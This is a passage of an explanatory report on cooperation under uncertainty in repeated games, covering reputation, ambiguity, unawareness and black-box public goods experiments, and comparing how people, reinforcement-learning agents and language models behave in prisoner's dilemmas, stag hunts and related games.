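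A later experiment instead removed the doubt about types. In each session, ten first movers and ten second movers played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the second mover saw the first mover's choice before replying. Everyone played five games against different partners, knowing that a second experiment would follow but not what it would involve. The experimenters then explained that the second part was five more games with new partners, in which the first movers could see everything their new partner had done in the first part. Because the experimenters told both sides who could see what, a second mover with a selfish record knew that his partner could see it. In a control version, the second movers' records stayed hidden.

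Cooperation was about as common when second movers' records were shown as when they were hidden, and in general somewhat more common. The reputation theory predicts instead that cooperation should collapse once selfish second movers have revealed themselves. With this experiment's payoffs, a first mover should trust her partner in the tenth round only if she thinks the chance that he plays tit-for-tat is at least 4/7, and a single last-round betrayal on his record reduces that chance to zero. Yet first movers who had rarely trusted anyone in the first part tended to cooperate more in the second, even when their partner's record was not very cooperative.

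The experimenters explain this with a simpler theory. Each player guesses how many rounds the other will keep reciprocating and uses that guess to plan when to stop. The guess need not match what a rational partner would do. Cooperating until the next-to-last round is worthwhile even for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to stop in any round. A record of cooperation up to round eight proves that the partner is not committed to tit-for-tat, but it also suggests that seven or eight rounds of cooperation are fairly safe, and people seem to give the second inference more weight.

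Conversations between players also support this. Kagel and McGee (2014) studied the messages that team-mates wrote to each other while playing the game in teams of two. The teams tried to guess when the other side would defect so that they could defect one round earlier. They did not discuss what the other side believed about them or try to pass for an irrational player. But some people do build reputations. Reuben and Suetens (2012) let second movers choose differently depending on whether the current round was the last. Between a third and two thirds of those who cooperated did so only while the game would continue. These players may simply have wanted to keep a good arrangement going, which requires much less reasoning than the 1982 equilibrium.

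### How language models play the last round

Language models produce similar curves, some of them much sharper. Affonso gave each model the exact number of rounds, and most games had ten. These are some of the cooperation rates, averaged over all the social dilemmas and all co-players:

| Model (developer) | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
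| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso distinguishes three patterns. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall cooperation rate of the 25 models at 71.5 per cent, keeps cooperating in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates about half the time until round nine and then always defects. GPT-5 Nano, which had the lowest overall rate at 1.5 per cent, hardly cooperates. People usually cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds, so Claude Opus 4.6 is above the human range and Gemini 3 Pro is below it.

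The first pattern looks very much like the committed Rosa. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 per cent of rounds after its co-player had cooperated and in 4.5 per cent after a defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. It seems to play the last round like any other. Its cooperation rate was 57 per cent in round ten and almost the same in round nine, so the round-ten rate probably reflects how many of its co-players had just cooperated.

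Affonso reads the Gemini pattern as the reputation building of the 1982 model, and notes that the Gemini models wrote about "trust" and "reputation" until round nine and about defecting in round ten. This is possible, but there is a simpler explanation. A player who knows that the co-player plays tit-for-tat should cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, even without any doubt about types or concern about the co-player's beliefs. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4.1 and the larger Claude models played only against fixed programs, which had no beliefs to influence. They also played each combination of game and program just once, so their percentages are rough. GPT-5 Nano played against other models as well, so its row is less comparable with the rest.

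To test the reputation theory, an experimenter would have to vary the model's beliefs about its co-player. The experimenter could state in the prompt that the other player is a tit-for-tat program with probability p, then raise p from below the theoretical threshold to above it. Affonso's prompts include neither types nor probabilities.

His results do show what a distribution of types might look like for language models. He classifies ten of the 25 models as strict reciprocators, which usually cooperate after cooperation and rarely after defection. An agent paired at random with one of the 25 would have a 40 per cent chance of meeting a strict reciprocator. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that is enough for Carl to cooperate in the two-round game but not for the three-round pattern. Even this is too optimistic, because the ten include GPT-4.1, which almost always defected in the last round.

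The distribution of types also changes as new models are released. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. Harsanyi's device assumes that everyone knows the current distribution, so an agent that relied on last year's figures could be badly wrong about a new model from a familiar family.

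### Whether language models update their beliefs

Even with the right distribution, an agent has to learn from what its co-player does and then act on what it learns. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, examined these two steps separately in three models whose internals can be inspected (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). They measured each model's beliefs by asking it directly and by training a linear formula to read the answer from the numbers the network computes just before it chooses a move. They call beliefs measured the second way internal beliefs, meaning only that the numbers contain the information, not that the model uses it.

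In one of their games, the prompt describes two possible types of opponent. One plays action A with probability 0.28 and the other with probability 0.63. A player who starts with even odds and sees A should lower the probability of the first type from 0.5 to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.63), or about 0.31. More generally, Bayes' rule fixes how far each observation should move the belief:

change in log odds = log(π₁(x) / π₂(x)),

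where x is the observed action and π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two types give it.

In the early rounds, Llama 3.1's internal beliefs moved in the right direction and by about the right amount. Later they moved too little, and by round ten the correlation between actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. The models' stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less well from the start. Identifying the type was also harder when it took more steps. With the opponent's probabilities written in the prompt, the formula identified the type more than 75 per cent of the time for the larger models. When the types differed only in their payoffs, so that the model had to work out what each type would do, accuracy sometimes fell almost to chance.

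The models also made poor use of their opponents' past moves. These moves were enough to estimate an opponent's strategy well, and choosing the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. Llama 3.1 achieved only 34.4 per cent of the possible improvement over choosing at random. This was partly due to a bias towards the label A. Models often chose the best action with a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but were much less reliable when it was labelled B.

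Sobotka and colleagues required the models to answer with a single letter, so the models could not reason in writing. The three models are also fairly small. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer OpenAI model, showed almost no gap between belief and action in games with two actions, but the gap returned in games with three. The results are therefore a warning about these models under these conditions, and a model that can write out its reasoning may well do better.

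However, the task was easier than the one in the 1982 model. The opponents followed fixed probabilities and never reacted to anything, whereas Carl has to judge whether Rosa is sincere or imitating, and Rosa has to judge what he has concluded. Carl also learns nothing from early cooperation. The informative moves come near the end, when the tested models had become slow to revise their beliefs, so such a model might keep trusting a co-player for a round or two after the evidence no longer supported it.

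A model can also play well without identifying its opponent. When the types differed only in their payoffs, the larger models' internal beliefs about the type were least accurate, but they chose the best reply more often than in the easier versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest the models may have responded directly to the history of moves. People in the experiment with open records seem to have done something similar, since they cooperated with partners who had already shown they were not committed to tit-for-tat.

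## Ambiguity about payoffs and about what co-players will do

A buyer's agent that follows Harsanyi's method needs probabilities, such as the one-half chance that a shop would sell the laptop for 450 dollars. If the agent has never dealt with the shop, it may be unable to settle on a single probability because many fit what it knows equally well. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity and distinguish it from risk, where the agent knows the probabilities. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) traces the distinction back at least to the economist Frank Knight in 1921.

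### Two urns

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example of two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls, red and black in an unstated proportion. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but many would rather bet on the 50–50 urn, whichever colour wins.

No single probability can explain this. Someone who prefers the 50–50 urn for a bet on red must think the chance of red in the other urn is below one half. If she also prefers it for a bet on black, she must think the same about black, and the two chances then add up to less than one. *Ambiguity and Social Interaction* (Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, 2007) reports that most participants in such experiments are cautious about unknown odds, but a sizeable minority seek them out. The same person can also be cautious in one situation and bold in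 another.

A standard model of the cautious majority is maxmin expected utility, which *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) credits to Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989). A maxmin player has a set C of probability distributions that she considers possible. For each action a, she works out the average payoff under every distribution π in C and keeps the lowest. She then chooses the action whose lowest average is highest:

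maximise over a: min over π in C of E_π[u(a)].

If she considers every mix of colours possible in the unknown urn, a bet on either colour is worth nothing in the worst case, while a bet on the 50–50 urn is worth half the prize. A weighted form also allows for optimism by giving the lowest average payoff a weight of α and the highest a weight of 1 − α. Setting α = 1 gives the pure worst-case rule, and α = 0 gives the pure best-case rule.

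### A public good with an unknown return

Suppose four players play the public goods game with 10 units each and a multiplier of either 3 or 5. A contributed unit therefore returns 0.75 or 1.25 to its owner, who could have kept it and had 1. If q is the chance that the multiplier is 5, the average return is

0.75(1 − q) + 1.25q = 0.75 + 0.5q,

so a player who cares only about her own payoff should contribute if q is above one half.

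If the experimenter instead tells players only that q lies between 0.3 and 0.8, the average return could be anything from 0.90 to 1.15. A player who assumes the worst case, 0.90, keeps her money, while one who assumes the best case, 1.15, contributes. Under the weighted rule, the return is 1.15 − 0.25α, so a player contributes if α is below 0.6. If the experimenter had announced the midpoint, 0.55, the return would have been 1.025, and every player who goes by averages would have contributed.

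If four players follow the worst-case rule, each keeps 10 units. If all four contributed everything instead, each would receive 30 units with a multiplier of 3 and 50 with a multiplier of 5. Players who follow the rule are not wrong about their own return from contributing, but the game is a social dilemma only with the lower multiplier, and they play as if that were probably the one they faced.

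### Doubt about a co-player's choice

In this example, the return on a unit doesn't depend on what the others contribute. In most games, a player also has to predict the co-players' choices, and she may not fully trust her prediction. Eichberger and colleagues describe such a player with two numbers. She gives a weight of λ to the best thing the co-player could do for her, a weight of γ to the worst, and the rest to her prediction π. An action s is then worth

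V(s) = λM(s) + γm(s) + (1 − λ − γ)E_π[u(s)],

where M(s) and m(s) are its best and worst possible payoffs. An equilibrium under ambiguity is a pair of such beliefs in which each player predicts only actions that really are best for the co-player, given the co-player's own doubts. If λ and γ are both zero, this is a Nash equilibrium.

In this report's first stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 4, a failed stag hunt 0, and a hare 3 if the other player hunts the stag or 2 if the other player also hunts a hare. A player who predicts that the other will hunt the stag, but gives a weight of γ to the worst case, values the stag at 4(1 − γ) and the hare at 3(1 − γ) + 2γ. This player abandons the stag if γ is above one third, so two players with γ = 0.4 cannot sustain the better equilibrium and both hunt hares.

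The same pessimism can increase effort in a different game. Two neighbours share a drain that either can clear alone. A clear drain adds 3 to each neighbour's payoff, and doing the work subtracts 1. In a Nash equilibrium, one neighbour clears the drain and gets 2, while the other does nothing and gets 3. But a neighbour who expects the other to do the work, and gives a weight of γ to the chance that nobody does it, values doing nothing at 3(1 − γ). If γ is above one third, this is less than the 2 she gets by clearing the drain herself, so two neighbours with γ = 0.4 will both clear it.

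In the stag hunt, a player's effort is worthwhile only if the partner also makes an effort, so economists call their efforts strategic complements. In the drain example, one player's effort makes the other's less worthwhile, so the efforts are strategic substitutes. Each player benefits from the other's effort in both games, so the worst case is a co-player who makes none. Fear of that case discourages effort when efforts are complements and encourages it when they are substitutes. *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2002) applies this reasoning to voluntary donations and shows that greater uncertainty can reduce free-riding.

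Pessimism can also help sellers at the buyers' expense. Eichberger and colleagues consider two firms that choose how much to produce, each fearing that the other will flood the market. With their demand curve, a unit cost of 0.1 and no optimism, raising γ from 0 to 0.4 lowers each firm's output from 0.30 to about 0.28 and raises its profit by about 6 per cent. Output moves part of the way towards the cartel level without any agreement between the firms. If the firms choose prices instead, pessimism makes both charge less, because each fears being undercut.

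Experiments with people partly support the theory. In one, participants tended to contribute more than in the Nash equilibrium when only the largest contribution counted, as with the drain, and less when only the smallest counted, as in the stag hunt. Another experiment, with 181 students in Delhi and Exeter, included games with a safe action, which paid the same whatever the co-player did. Among row players matched with someone from the same place, 63 and 73 per cent chose the safe action in two games with strategic complements, and 13 and 17 per cent chose the Nash action. In two games with strategic substitutes, 50 and 67 per cent chose the safe action.

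Ordinary risk aversion could produce the same choices, so the result is not decisive. The students' reactions to unfamiliar opponents also cast some doubt on the explanation. Exeter students played against both local and Indian opponents, and in three of the four games, fewer row players chose the safe action against the Indian opponents than against the local ones, though one might expect the reverse.

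### A target that might be anywhere

Climate negotiations have another kind of uncertainty, because nobody knows exactly how much effort is enough to prevent a disaster. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard game with language models. Six players have 40 units each and pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, they keep what they have left; otherwise, they lose all their savings with probability p. The paper reports that in the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games when p was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent.

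These players knew the target, which makes cooperation easier than it looks. Suppose p is 90 per cent and everyone is about to give 20 units, exactly enough. A player who held back 2 units would have 22 left instead of 20, but the group would miss the target, so on average she would keep only 2.2. Since the group needs every player's full contribution to reach the target, nobody wants to give less.

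If the target is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 60 and 180, a pool of 120 units falls short half the time, and each player keeps 20 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 11 units on average. A player now gains by holding back 2 units, because the chance of falling short rises only from 50 to about 52 per cent and she keeps about 11.8 units on average. If players can give any amount, they keep reducing their contributions until each gives a little over 12 units. The pool then has only about a 12 per cent chance of reaching the target, and the players average 5.7 units each. The average target is still 120, but the uncertainty has turned a coordination problem into a social dilemma.

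This calculation assumes that the players know the odds. If they know only the range of possible targets, assuming the worst about the target can restore cooperation, because they all act as if it were 180. It is then an equilibrium for each player to give 30 units and keep 10, since a player who gives nothing expects to keep only 4. But if the players are just as pessimistic about each other, they expect the pool to fall short whatever they do, so they give nothing.

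### Learning agents that cannot tell whether their interests align

Human groups tend to provide less of a public good when its returns are uncertain, according to studies cited by Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*. They tested whether the same is true of reinforcement-learning agents, which start without a strategy and learn from the rewards their actions bring.

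Ten agents, each a small neural network, trained on a two-player public goods game with a multiplier f that ranged from 0.5 to 3.5. Each player has 4 coins and either contributes them all or keeps them. When f is below 1, contributing destroys value. Between 1 and 2 the game is a social dilemma, and above 2 a player gains by contributing. In each training period, two randomly chosen agents played 200 rounds with the same multiplier. In the uncertain condition, each agent saw f with a random error whose standard deviation was 2, which is large compared with the range of f. Strictly, this is risk rather than ambiguity, because the errors follow a fixed distribution. But the agents were not given that distribution and had to learn from rewards how much to rely on their readings.

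Orzan and colleagues then tried three aids to cooperation:

- **Reputation.** Each agent has a good or bad mark that its partner can see. It earns a good mark by cooperating with a well-marked partner or defecting against a badly marked one.
- **Steering agents.** Some of the ten agents don't learn. They cooperate with well-marked partners whenever their own noisy reading of f is at least 1.
- **Intrinsic rewards.** Most of an agent's reward comes from the payoff it would get against a copy of itself, and only a tenth from the actual game.

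These are the cooperation rates at the end of training, averaged over 20 runs. Steering agents make up half the pool in the columns that include them.

| True multiplier | No error | Error | Error, reputation | Error, reputation, steering | Error, intrinsic rewards | Error, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 22% | 34% | 31% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 25% | 57% | 36% | 33% |
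| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 33% | 64% | 45% | 71% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 65% | 83% | 78% | 91% |

The fall from 98 to 40 per cent in the last row is the most striking, because contributing is each agent's best choice there whatever the other does. Some loss is unavoidable when an agent can't read the multiplier accurately. The average multiplier in training was 2, at which a coin returns exactly its own value, so an agent without memory should contribute whenever its reading is above 2. With a true multiplier of 3.5, it would then contribute about 77 per cent of the time. The trained agents contributed only about half as often, so they were more cautious than they needed to be, given their information.

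The fall from 78 to 16 per cent in the social dilemma is harder to interpret, because 78 per cent cooperation is surprising when each agent does better by keeping its coins. Agents trained with a simpler learning method defected in the same game without any error. Orzan and colleagues suggest that their networks may have carried over behaviour learned in the larger part of the range, where cooperation is the better choice.

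All three aids still worked under uncertainty, but they also raised cooperation where it destroys value. With 90 per cent steering agents and reputation, agents cooperated 45 per cent of the time at a multiplier of 0.5. Combining intrinsic rewards with reputation and steering agents largely corrected this. The reputation system used the true multiplier, which the agents did not know, to decide when to update the marks. Outside a sandbox, somebody would have to supply that information. An agent that remembered its earlier readings could average them and soon estimate the multiplier quite accurately, so the experiment probably overstates how long this uncertainty would last.

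### People who know their opponent's strategy

The opposite approach is to remove all doubt about what the co-player will do. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer and told them it would play grim trigger, which means cooperating until they defected once and then defecting for the rest of the game. After each round, the game continued with a known probability δ.

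Each player got 75 points in a round if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 120 and the cooperator got 15. Against an opponent who plays grim trigger (cooperating until the other player defects, then always defecting), always cooperating earns an average of 75/(1 − δ) points and always defecting earns 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the probability of another round. The two are equal at δ = 0.5, so a player who wants as many points as possible should always cooperate above that value and always defect below it. If she thought the opponent was equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect, cooperation would require a δ of at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

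First-round cooperation rose steeply with the chance of continuation:

| Participants | Lowest δ | Highest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10% (δ = 0.1) | 76% (δ = 0.7) |
| Online workers | 26% (δ = 0.1) | 74% (δ = 0.7) |
| Students, mostly longer games | 15% (δ = 0.1) | 78% (δ = 0.85) |

Duffy and colleagues estimate that this response is much stronger than in earlier experiments where people played each other, especially among the first group of students. This suggests that doubt about the co-player normally weakens people's response to the incentives, although the comparison is between separate experiments.

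Yet only 1 to 3 per cent of participants played every game as the theory prescribes. Between 40 and 54 per cent cooperated at least once after defecting, which could only lose them points because the computer never cooperated again after a defection. Many also cooperated at first, then defected in a round they guessed would be the last. This became more common with experience, even though the chance of the game ending was the same in every round.

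These errors make experiments between people harder to interpret. People sometimes defect suddenly after a run of mutual cooperation even when their partner is a computer whose strategy they know, so a player who does this to another person may not have lost trust in her partner. Some of the behaviour that researchers attribute to uncertainty about co-players would therefore remain without that uncertainty.

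### Language models and unknown odds

Evidence on language models comes mainly from urn experiments. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues offered several small open models a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing a red ball from either urn won the same prize. Most models chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, far more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo3-7B appeared neutral, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options. The tests of language models in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) also include a question based on Ellsberg's work.

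The near-perfect preference for the known urn may be weaker than it looks. Both urns offered the same prize, so a model that rated them equally could choose the known one every time and give up nothing. To measure the strength of the preference, an experimenter has to vary the prize. The Delhi and Exeter experiment did this with an urn of 90 balls and three bets, where students knew the number of winning balls for only one bet. When all the bets paid the same, 73 per cent chose the known one, and the experimenters then varied its prize to see when people would switch. Tak and colleagues also let the models bet only on red. A model that assigned red a lower probability than black in the unknown urn would make the same choices, so the test doesn't rule out that the models used a single probability for red, whereas Ellsberg's pair of bets would.

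Even an accurate measure of a model's attitude to urn bets would not establish how it behaves in games. In the student experiment, people who preferred the safe action in games were, if anything, slightly less likely to prefer the bet with known odds. Unlike the draw of a ball, a co-player's choice depends on reasons that a player can try to work out.

Experimenters can also learn little from withholding the odds unless models respond to them when they are stated. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three models cooperated more in a public goods game as the known multiplier rose from 1.1 to 2.0 and 2.9. But in the climate game, Huynh and colleagues found that four of five models gave about 20 units at every positive level of risk, although giving improves a player's expected payoff only when the risk is above one half. When asked separately, several models correctly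 identified which plan had the higher payoff at a given risk, but they still contributed the same amount. When the prompt stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered, one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave about 8 units at a risk of 10 per cent and 20 at 90 per cent.

A model that gives 20 units whatever the risk will probably also give 20 when the risk is unknown, so an experimenter would learn nothing about its attitude to ambiguity. The public good with a multiplier of 3 or 5 allows a better test. An experimenter could first state the chance of the high multiplier as 0.3, 0.55 and 0.8 in separate games and check that contributions rise, then tell the same model only the range. If it contributed at 0.55 but not when it knew only the range, that would be evidence of ambiguity aversion in a game.

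## Playing without being told the rules or the other side's payoffs

A player who is unsure whether a public good's multiplier is 3 or 5 still knows how many people are playing, what they can do and which number is in doubt. Agents often know less. A buyer's agent may know what a laptop is worth to the buyer but not what the shop gains by selling it. In an unfamiliar market, an agent may know neither side's payoffs and see only what it earns after each choice. It may also be unaware that some action or player exists.

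Harsanyi's types can represent a player who doesn't know the payoffs, including her own, because she can list the possibilities and give each a probability. This doesn't work for unawareness, because a possibility she is unaware of isn't on her list.

### Actions and players an agent has never considered

Suppose the shop asks 550 dollars for a laptop worth 600 to the buyer, and can add an 80-dollar handling fee after the buyer's agent accepts. An agent that thinks 10 per cent of shops do this values the deal at 50 − 8 = 42 dollars, and may accept or ask about fees first. An agent that has never considered such fees values the deal at 50 dollars and has no reason to ask.

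The unaware agent has no opinion about the fee, which is different from giving it a zero or near-zero probability. An agent that gives the fee a probability of zero is certain that there will be no fee, and could bet on it. In the standard model of knowledge, a player who doesn't know whether something is true knows that she doesn't know it, but an unaware player lacks that knowledge too.

The two agents also learn differently. Bayes' rule shifts probability among possibilities that an agent already considers, but it can't add a new one. If the shop promises not to charge a handling fee and the first agent believes it, that agent values the deal at 50 dollars instead of 42. The unaware agent learns from the same promise that shops can add charges after a sale, and it may start to worry about other charges.

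Game theorists therefore give each player a subjective game, which contains only the players and actions she is aware of, and her view of what each co-player is aware of. In the agent's game, the purchase ends when it accepts. The shop's game has one more move, adding the fee, and the shop may know that the agent's game leaves it out. The agent accepts because that is best in its game, the shop adds the fee, and the buyer loses 30 dollars. If both sides knew about the fee, the agent would expect any shop that could charge it to do so, and would refuse. Once the fee appears, the agent has to replace its game with a larger one that includes it.

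Martin, Gonzalez and colleagues (2013) had pairs of people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma at four levels of information. At the lowest level, participants saw their own actions and results, but the experimenters didn't tell them that another person was involved. At the second level, they knew about the other person. At the third, they could also see that person's actions and results, and at the highest, they had the whole payoff table. Cooperation increased with information, mainly because more players reciprocated.

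### The black box

*Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that hid both the rules and the co-players from participants. In each of 20 rounds, participants received 40 virtual coins and could keep them or put some into a "black box". They were told that the box used a mathematical function with a random component to convert coins put in to coins paid out, and that the function would stay the same throughout. The experimenters didn't mention other people.

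The box was really a public goods game. In every round, the computer sorted the participants into new groups of four, multiplied each group's coins by 1.6 or 6.4, and divided the result equally. A coin therefore returned 0.4 or 1.6 coins to the person who put it in. The "random component" was the other three people's contributions. In a later black box experiment with 216 participants, 123 wrote afterwards that the experiment was about risk, gambling or investing, and at most five mentioned anything social.

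With the lower multiplier, participants earn the most by keeping every coin. Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, report that when the rules, payoffs and co-players were all hidden, contributions started at 40 to 50 per cent and fell to about 15 per cent by the final round. Contributions were much the same among participants who knew the rules and could see what their group had contributed, so with this multiplier, hiding all three at once made almost no difference to average cooperation.

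Nax and colleagues found that participants in the black box adjusted by trial and error. They repeated their last contribution 23 per cent of the time after their earnings fell, compared with 33 per cent after their earnings held steady or rose. When they changed their contribution, they changed it by an average of 11.4 coins after a fall and 9.2 coins otherwise. They were also more likely to return to their previous contribution if a new one had earned them less. Participants who knew the rules showed broadly the same patterns.

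### Learning or disappointment

Contributions fall in most repeated public goods games. A common explanation is that many people are willing to contribute if others do, and cut back when they find that some don't. This can't explain the decline in the black box, where participants didn't know they were playing with other people. Part of the usual decline may therefore come from people learning which choices earn them more.

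Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, tested this idea further. If people learn from their earnings, they should learn more slowly when those earnings depend mostly on others. With N players and a return of m per coin, the share of the range of possible earnings that a player controls is

i = |1 − m| / (|1 − m| + m(N − 1)).

The numerator is how much she changes her own earnings by contributing everything, as a fraction of her coins, and m(N − 1) is the most she can receive from the others. They varied this share in new 16-round black boxes:

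| Players | Return per coin | Share under own control | Final contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | just over 50% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | just over 50% |

Contributions in the easiest version started at 46 per cent. People could also learn in the harder versions, but they needed more time. When Burton-Chellew and West replaced the hidden people with computer players that contributed at random, and extended the game to 40 rounds, final contributions in the harder versions fell to 31 and 27 per cent.

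The same pattern appears in published games where people knew the rules. Across 237 of these games, with 17,940 participants, contributions began at 49 per cent on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. Contributions fell faster when players had more control over their own earnings. Burton-Chellew and West also tested explanations based on fairness and altruism, but these fitted the data less well. They conclude that people in general are not altruistically motivated and "instead learn to help themselves".

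Players who were given the rules can produce the same average as players who weren't, but for different reasons, so the similarity doesn't establish that the informed players misunderstood the rules. Burton-Chellew and West accept that the similar curves don't prove that informed players were learning from their payoffs, but they would otherwise consider the similarity a remarkable coincidence. The original experiment also put people in new groups every round, which gave informed players little opportunity to reciprocate. Information did increase cooperation in the experiment by Martin and colleagues, where players stayed in pairs.

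Researchers also disagree about how many people are confused. Early studies estimated that about half of participants were. Later ones, which asked people how much they would contribute for each amount that others might give, put the share at 4 to 10 per cent. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 per cent of participants said they had not fully understood the task, but this figure would not include people who wrongly believed they had understood it.

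*Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, 2015) reports that participants stopped matching others' contributions when they were shown everyone's earnings, which made the consequences of contributing clearer. Anyone who understood the game could have worked out these earnings, so this looks like evidence that participants had been confused. However, showing earnings may also encourage people to compete over who earns most.

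The best evidence for confusion comes from ten games with a return above 1, where contributing everything was best for both the individual and the group. People began by contributing only 66 per cent on average. Spite could explain this, but altruism can't, and neither can disappointment, because the game had just begun. Learning probably causes some of the usual decline in contributions, but these experiments don't establish how much.

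### Seeing only one side of the payoff table

People who know their own payoffs don't have to discover them by trial and error, but they may still have trouble predicting their co-players. Alshaikhmubarak, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing me, knowing you*, compared participants who saw only their own payoffs with participants who saw both sides'. Everyone met a randomly chosen partner in each of 40 rounds and learned afterwards what that partner had done. These are the shares who chose stag in a stag hunt, or cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma:

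| Game and rounds | Own payoffs only | Both sides' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, 1–10 | 23% | 88% |
| Stag hunt, 31–40 | 11% | 82% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 1–10 | 13% | 43% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 31–40 | 4% | 11% |

The gap in the stag hunt is very large and doesn't close. As in the first section's stag hunt, hunting the stag was the better choice only if the partner was more than 2/3 likely to hunt it too. A hunter who can't see her partner's payoffs doesn't know whether the partner even wants the stag. If she treats the partner's two choices as equally likely, she goes for the hare. Her partners see this and become more pessimistic too. Alshaikhmubarak and colleagues estimated a learning model in which information about the partner's payoffs affected people's initial choices and how they learned from later rounds.

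Seeing the partner's payoffs tripled early cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though those payoffs shouldn't matter to a selfish player. Most of the difference disappeared as players with and without this information learned to defect.

Showing both sides' payoffs lets each player see what the partner wants and also expect the partner to know what she wants. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Even a complete table gives only amounts of money, and people may also care about fairness. In *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more Nash equilibrium play?*, Kauffeldt and Rau showed participants how others actually ranked the outcomes, which had a further significant effect on how often participants played an equilibrium.

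Other stag hunts suggest that the result depends on the setting. Liu and Riyanto, in *Information transparency and equilibrium selection in coordination games*, also found that people chose the better equilibrium more often when they knew how their payoffs were determined. But in *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026), 45 pairs played without knowing the rules or the payoffs, and both partners reached the stag in 56 per cent of rounds. Their task was easier because players kept the same partner and could watch that partner move. A shared stag was also worth four times as much as a hare, so a player needed only a one-in-four chance of being joined to do as well on average by hunting the stag.

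The same paper simulates learners that begin by choosing at random and then favour whatever has been rewarded. At first, both players try the stag in only a quarter of rounds, so fast learners often settle on hares before they discover the value of a shared stag. When the stag was worth four hares, fast learners settled on it about half the time, compared with about 90 per cent for the slowest learners.

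The effect of payoff information can also change as a game goes on. Alshaikhmubarak and colleagues cite a market competition experiment by Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in which participants faced a tension similar to the prisoner's dilemma. Some participants could see what each possible choice would have earned against their rival's last move. This helped them cooperate during the first 30 rounds, but from about round 150 to round 600 they cooperated less than participants without it. Forty rounds may therefore be too few to establish the lasting effect of payoff information in a social dilemma.

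### Language models without the task description

Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, ran a similar experiment with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. Their prompts normally contain a role, a task description, an objective and a memory of earlier rounds. In one test, they removed the task description from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the models had to work out the game by trial and error.

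The objective was Nash equilibrium play, which in this game means mutual defection. Without extra training, the models moved only slightly towards it. After training, they were 11.15 per cent more likely to reach it. This result measures how well the models learned to defect, so it can't show whether hiding the rules makes them more or less cooperative.

The models may also have known more about the game than they were meant to. Huh and Mohapatra describe removing the task description but don't mention removing the role, and their example of a role is a player in the prisoner's dilemma. If the role was left in, the models still had the name of the game. Their training methods also include questions about which actions lead to which payoffs, so the trained models may have learned the missing rules from those questions.

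Removing the name would not fully solve the problem. Language models are trained on many descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, so they can recognise it from two options and a few payoffs and fill in the rest, as they probably do with Affonso's prompt. If a model fills in the hidden payoffs correctly, hiding them will appear to have no effect. If the hidden game is a stag hunt, the model may defect because it has assumed the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

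Changing the payoff numbers does little to disguise a well-known game. Multiplying the prisoner's dilemma payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 17 and adding 6 gives the unfamiliar values 91, 57, 23 and 6. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma because the order of the payoffs hasn't changed, and a capable model can recognize that.

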